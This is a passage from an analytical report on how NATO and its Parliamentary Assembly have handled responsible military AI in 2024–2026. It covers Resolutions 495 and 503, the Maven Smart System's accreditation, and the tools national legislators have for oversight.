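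NATO's revised strategy lists a greater contribution to international norms among its desired outcomes. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025) credits NATO with a "leading role" in promoting responsible military AI. The praise is probably partly a courtesy, since the centre houses GC REAIM's secretariat and was hosting a meeting alongside NATO's summit. The description is fair for the principles, because 32 countries accept them, but harder to defend for certification.

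### Faster adoption and restraint

In the same resolution, the Assembly calls for faster adoption of AI and warns that the pace of adoption strains oversight. The committee argues that these positions are compatible, starting from Clement's premise that armed forces will use AI in any event. An Ally that stays out would then lose military strength and have less say in the rules, so democracies should adopt AI and set conditions for its use at the same time. The requests also support this argument, because joint standards make forces more effective and easier to hold to account, and public trust makes it easier to buy and field new systems.

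Much of this is persuasive. Neither a ban on certain autonomous weapons nor a rule that people control nuclear weapons would slow down software that schedules repairs or translates documents. Agreed labels for photographs would speed up the vehicle tool's development and make its errors easier to trace. An Ally can have both speed and restraint in cases like these, and critics who think the two always conflict are wrong.

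The case is weaker when speed and care require the same time and people. Suppose an enemy camouflages its vehicles in a new way, and the developers send an update that can recognise them. Retesting takes six weeks, but the unit at the front wants the update tonight. Clement's advice to balance political and military considerations does not settle whether the unit should wait. Officials could settle this in advance with a guideline "on the ground". It might allow the unit to use the update at once, provided that two analysts confirm every box and the army completes the tests within the six weeks.

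Shared oversight raises the same difficulty. Civilian officials and regulators need time to understand a system, and few people know both machine learning and military operations. If governments require more people to review each system without training or hiring more reviewers, either projects will be delayed or reviewers will sign papers they have not had time to read. NATO's planning process gives ministries a reason to prefer rushed reviews to delays, because it is meant to measure how far they have integrated AI, and nobody has proposed measuring how well they oversee it.

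## What followed, 2025 and 2026

NATO's Secretary General normally answers the Assembly's resolutions in writing a few months after the vote. Mark Rutte, who succeeded Stoltenberg in October 2024, therefore probably answered Resolution 495 in early 2025, but no public copy of a reply is known. The replies to the 2019 resolutions are available because the Danish parliament filed them among its public papers. NATO had marked them unclassified, so any reply from Rutte may be missing only because no parliament has put it online.

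Without the text of NATO's reply, outsiders cannot check how it answered each of the ten requests. Its older replies offer a clue to how it may respond to one of them, the call for a convention on lethal autonomous weapons. In NATO's replies of February 2020, Stoltenberg wrote about cyber defence that NATO "itself does not set norms" but supports work on them elsewhere, such as at the United Nations. NATO could easily give the same answer about autonomous weapons. This guess is weak, though, because NATO said in its revised AI strategy that it wanted to contribute more to international norms.

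NATO's actions in 2025 are better evidence of its priorities. In June its defence ministers approved a Rapid Adoption Action Plan to speed up the uptake of new technologies, according to NATO's *The Secretary General's Annual Report 2025* (2026). The same month, Allied leaders committed to investing 5% of GDP in defence and security by 2035. European Allies and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, a fifth more in real terms than in 2024. These steps fit the Assembly's wish to keep NATO's technological edge and Tonin's 2019 call for investment, but Russia's war explains them far better than any resolution does. No comparable plan for guidelines or shared oversight is publicly known.

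### Uncrewed systems and Resolution 503

The committee's next text on military technology was a report on uncrewed systems, meaning drones and their equivalents on land and at sea. Clement presented it as acting Rapporteur, and the committee adopted it at the Assembly's annual session in Ljubljana in October 2025. The Assembly's list of documents introduces the report with a line about rapidly evolving battlefield tactics. The resolution that the plenary adopted on 13 October is more informative about what the committee wanted from governments.

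The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's Resolution 503, *Preparing NATO for the Future of Uncrewed Warfare* (2025), contains eight requests. Neither the requests nor the preamble mentions AI, human control, testing, certification, the six Principles of Responsible Use or Resolution 495.

Part of this is reasonable, because a drone is not necessarily an AI system. If a pilot steers the drone by radio and decides when to strike, a person makes every important choice. But the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. An enemy can cut the pilot off by jamming the radio link, and the obvious remedy is onboard software that can complete the mission alone. If an army installed the vehicle tool from the earlier example on an attack drone for this purpose, no analyst would be there to reject a box around a school bus. Weingarten had raised the risks of autonomous systems in the committee two years before,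 and the Assembly had called for a convention on autonomous weapons in 2024. In Resolution 503, the Assembly welcomed the focus on "autonomy and unmanned systems" that DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator, planned for 2026, and attached no condition about human control.

Legislators repeat several of their 2024 requests, some almost word for word. They again want Allies to keep their technological edge while remaining aware of operational, ethical and legal challenges. They also renew their request for joint operational and tactical standards, this time for integrating uncrewed systems with older equipment, and for ethical and legal guidelines that work "on the ground". In the new preamble, they warn that armed forces must not overlook international law and binding rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) in order to deploy quickly. This is more specific than the Assembly's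 2024 concern that the pace of adoption strained oversight.

Resolution 503 is weaker on oversight than Resolution 495, which named the military, civilian and regulatory representatives who should share responsibility. It lists civilian oversight among the challenges of which governments should be "cognisant", which does not require them to act. Resolution 495, as printed in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Sfruttare le opportunità offerte da un uso responsabile dell'intelligenza artificiale*, closes with requests to align AI policy with the European Union and to support universal norms for military AI. Neither request has a counterpart in 2025. The Assembly did not withdraw them, and a resolution on drones need not repeat everything in a resolution on AI. But a minister looking for the legislators' current priorities would find much less about responsible use in the newer text.

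The requests about speed also create a testing problem that the Assembly does not resolve. It praises Ukraine for an online marketplace where soldiers order the military technology they need, and it wants soldiers in NATO countries to deal directly with developers. This clearly helps when an enemy changes tactics every few weeks, but it leaves even less time to retest each update, and a platoon cannot run the tests itself. The Assembly could easily have asked for marketplaces to list only products that a test centre has already checked, which could solve the problem.

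The choice of subject was probably a response to Russian drones repeatedly violating Allied airspace. NATO launched a new operation, Eastern Sentry, in September 2025 after these violations, and the Assembly voted the following month. NATO was also preoccupied with drones, and wrote in a text of 7 July 2026 that it was rapidly expanding its ability "to produce, operate and neutralise drones at scale".

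### The 2026 programme and the Berlin session

For 2026 the committee planned three reports, none of them devoted to AI. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly published abstracts in advance:

- Thordis Kolbrun Reykfjord Gylfadottir of Iceland took on research security, which largely means keeping Allied research from strengthening China's defence industry.
- Zan Mahnic of Slovenia took on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, as a cheaper defence against drones. Shooting down a cheap drone with an expensive missile is, in the abstract's words, "cheap to attack and expensive to defend".
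- Clement took on the financing and procurement of defence innovation. His subject is the "valley of death", the period in which a start-up has a working prototype but no long-term government contract, and often runs out of money.

The committee could most easily have returned to certification when it discussed procurement. Buyers could write NATO's certification standard into their contracts, if NATO finishes it. Resolution 495 had also asked governments to prioritise funding for start-ups that align with NATO's ethical and legal principles, and a recognised certificate would help identify them. If other Allies accepted the certificate too, it might also help a young company survive the "valley of death" between developing a technology and selling it.

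Clement's abstract mentions none of this. It covers access to capital, obstacles to procurement and help for small firms that want to grow. The full report may still discuss testing and certification, since the abstract is only one paragraph long and slow or duplicated testing is a plausible obstacle to procurement. But if the report treats them only as obstacles, the committee will have moved some distance from its 2024 position.

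The Assembly said it would publish the full reports after adopting them at the annual session, which took place in Berlin in November 2026. Rutte addressed the session on 23 November (NATO, 2026). The adopted texts do not appear to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the plenary passed anything on AI.

### The Maven Smart System

In March 2025, while the committee was working on drones, NATO bought a large AI system, the Maven Smart System, from the American software company Palantir. The system is for Allied Command Operations, the command responsible for NATO's military operations. It connects NATO's command and control systems, the software headquarters use to receive information and direct forces. It can run any AI model on top of these systems, including those of the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta.

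Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Four days later, NATO's communications agency, which delivered the system, confirmed in a letter that Maven met all the command's requirements. Staff had tested it for a year, including in several exercises. In one, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, Maven automated event scripting and the opposing force's responses. This is a sensible place to start, because a mistake would disrupt an exercise without hurting anyone, but it provides little evidence of how Maven would perform with real intelligence in a war.

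NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared Maven to operate on the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the Maven task force, said the clearance allowed NATO to use Maven "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

This accreditation concerns the protection of information, not whether Maven follows the six principles. Examiners typically check who can log in, whether an intruder could read or alter the data, and what happens if a server fails. If an army connected the vehicle tool to Maven and the tool marked a school bus as a missile launcher, a perfectly secure and properly examined system would still send that wrong label to the commander's screen.

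Security accreditation overlaps with checks against NATO's principles. Reliability under those principles includes security, and the logs that security staff keep would help investigators trace who saw the label and when. But accreditation would not normally establish whether the tool mistakes ordinary lorries from one region for military ones, whether the commander knows what a score of 0.8 means, or who is accountable for the strike. In July 2024 NATO wrote that it needed to better understand "accreditation and certification functions" for AI, which suggests that it did not consider its existing security accreditation sufficient.

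David's "everything" also fits poorly with the reliability principle, which calls for explicit and well-defined use cases. It does not contradict the principle, because he was talking about security clearance, but someone must still define the uses separately. Maven makes this laborious because staff can switch the underlying model. If a headquarters tested one model on summaries of patrol reports, found it satisfactory and then switched to another that leaves out different details, the earlier results would no longer apply. A serious assessment would have to cover each combination of model and task that matters, and NATO plans to add more models.

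No known public document shows that anyone assessed Maven against the six principles. The Joint Warfare Centre's account mentions no assessment, but it is a short news item and might have omitted one. Because Maven belongs to NATO, its owner should carry out the usual periodic self-assessment, and one may well exist. Publishing the date of the last assessment and the office responsible for it would reveal almost nothing to an enemy and would give legislators their first real example of the principles applied to a major system.

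### Uneven adoption and American suppliers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the principles will be harder to apply across the alliance than NATO expected in 2021. In a brief published on 24 November, the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) says that European NATO countries are adopting military AI unevenly and that the United States dominates both its military use and the industry. Tonin warned in 2019 that the gap between Allies must stay small enough to bridge, and it is still a problem seven years later.

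ICDS adds a difficulty that Tonin did not foresee. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the principles the Allies had agreed on. According to the brief, the second Trump administration then "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy" in its competition with China, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy prioritizes speed. If this is right, a European army can no longer assume that American weapons comply. It would have to ask for test records in the contract or do the testing itself, and a small Ally may not be able to do either.

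ICDS wants European Allies to be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without the United States, and to build a complete European AI industry. That position gives it some reason to stress dependence on the United States. The dependence is not total, since NATO can run a French model on Maven. Replacing the Maven platform would be much harder than replacing the model, because it connects the command systems to one another.

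The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, carried out the other study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends a code of conduct for NATO's dealings with AI companies. The code should address the formation of an exclusive group of suppliers and set rules for civilian software engineers in war zones. A common code could strengthen small Allies, because a company can ignore a request for test records more easily when it comes from one small ministry than when it comes from 32 governments.

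Kunertova also concludes that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI. They fall for phishing, have biases, and lose skills as they hand more tasks to machines. This conclusion is based on interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios, so it is expert judgment rather than measurement. But the loss of skills bears directly on governability, which depends on analysts who can still read a photograph unaided. Kunertova also points out that failures in complex systems are hard to tell apart from enemy interference, so even an alert analyst might not know whether to report a problem to the software developers or the counter-intelligence service.

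Kunertova advises NATO to deter adversaries by hiding its sensitive AI systems in a "black box" they cannot explain, while keeping internal accountability intact. NATO can do both if the people who check the systems have security clearance. But the advice is awkward for legislators, because NATO usually conceals from most members of parliament what it conceals from Moscow. Without outside reviewers, internal accountability amounts to the self-assessment that NATO already has.

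### What legislators can do

There is good reason to doubt the Assembly's influence, since it cannot compel NATO or any government to disclose a test result. Members of its Standing Committee, which includes the heads of the national delegations, do meet the ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council every year. NATO (2024) describes one such meeting, chaired by Stoltenberg, in February 2024. Members can raise Maven at these meetings, but the ambassadors don't have to give specific answers.

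The optimistic view rests on the delegates' role as members of national parliaments. Stoltenberg once told the Assembly that parliaments decide "the guidelines, the framework" for any government's defence policy, according to a NATO transcript. That overstates their role a little, but parliaments do vote on defence budgets, which are growing fast. Suppose a ministry wants €40 million to put the vehicle tool on its drones. A parliament with control over that money, unlike the Assembly, could release half of it and hold back the rest until the ministry presents the test results in a closed session.

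This works better for national systems than for Maven, because a minister asked about Maven can correctly reply that it belongs to NATO. The legislator then has to ask about the government's own part in NATO's decisions, such as whether the country's nominee to the Review Board has seen an assessment of Maven and, if not, whether the government will request one.

Some delegations have brought Resolution 495 to their national parliaments. The Dutch delegation named it in its report to the Staten-Generaal (2025) and attached the Assembly's texts, and the Italian parliament printed it as a document for both chambers. There is no well-known case of a delegate then using it to question a minister about military AI, though one could easily have gone unnoticed among questions put in 32 parliaments and more than twenty languages.

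Regular self-assessment would make such questions easier, and NATO has already tried it for cyber defence. Allies made a Cyber Defence Pledge in 2016, and Stoltenberg said in his 2020 reply to the Assembly that they had assessed their own cyber programmes and reported on progress in each of the previous three years. He credited the pledge with drawing senior politicians' attention and encouraging investment. Allies could report on the six principles in the same way, but the Assembly did not ask for this in 2024 or 2025.
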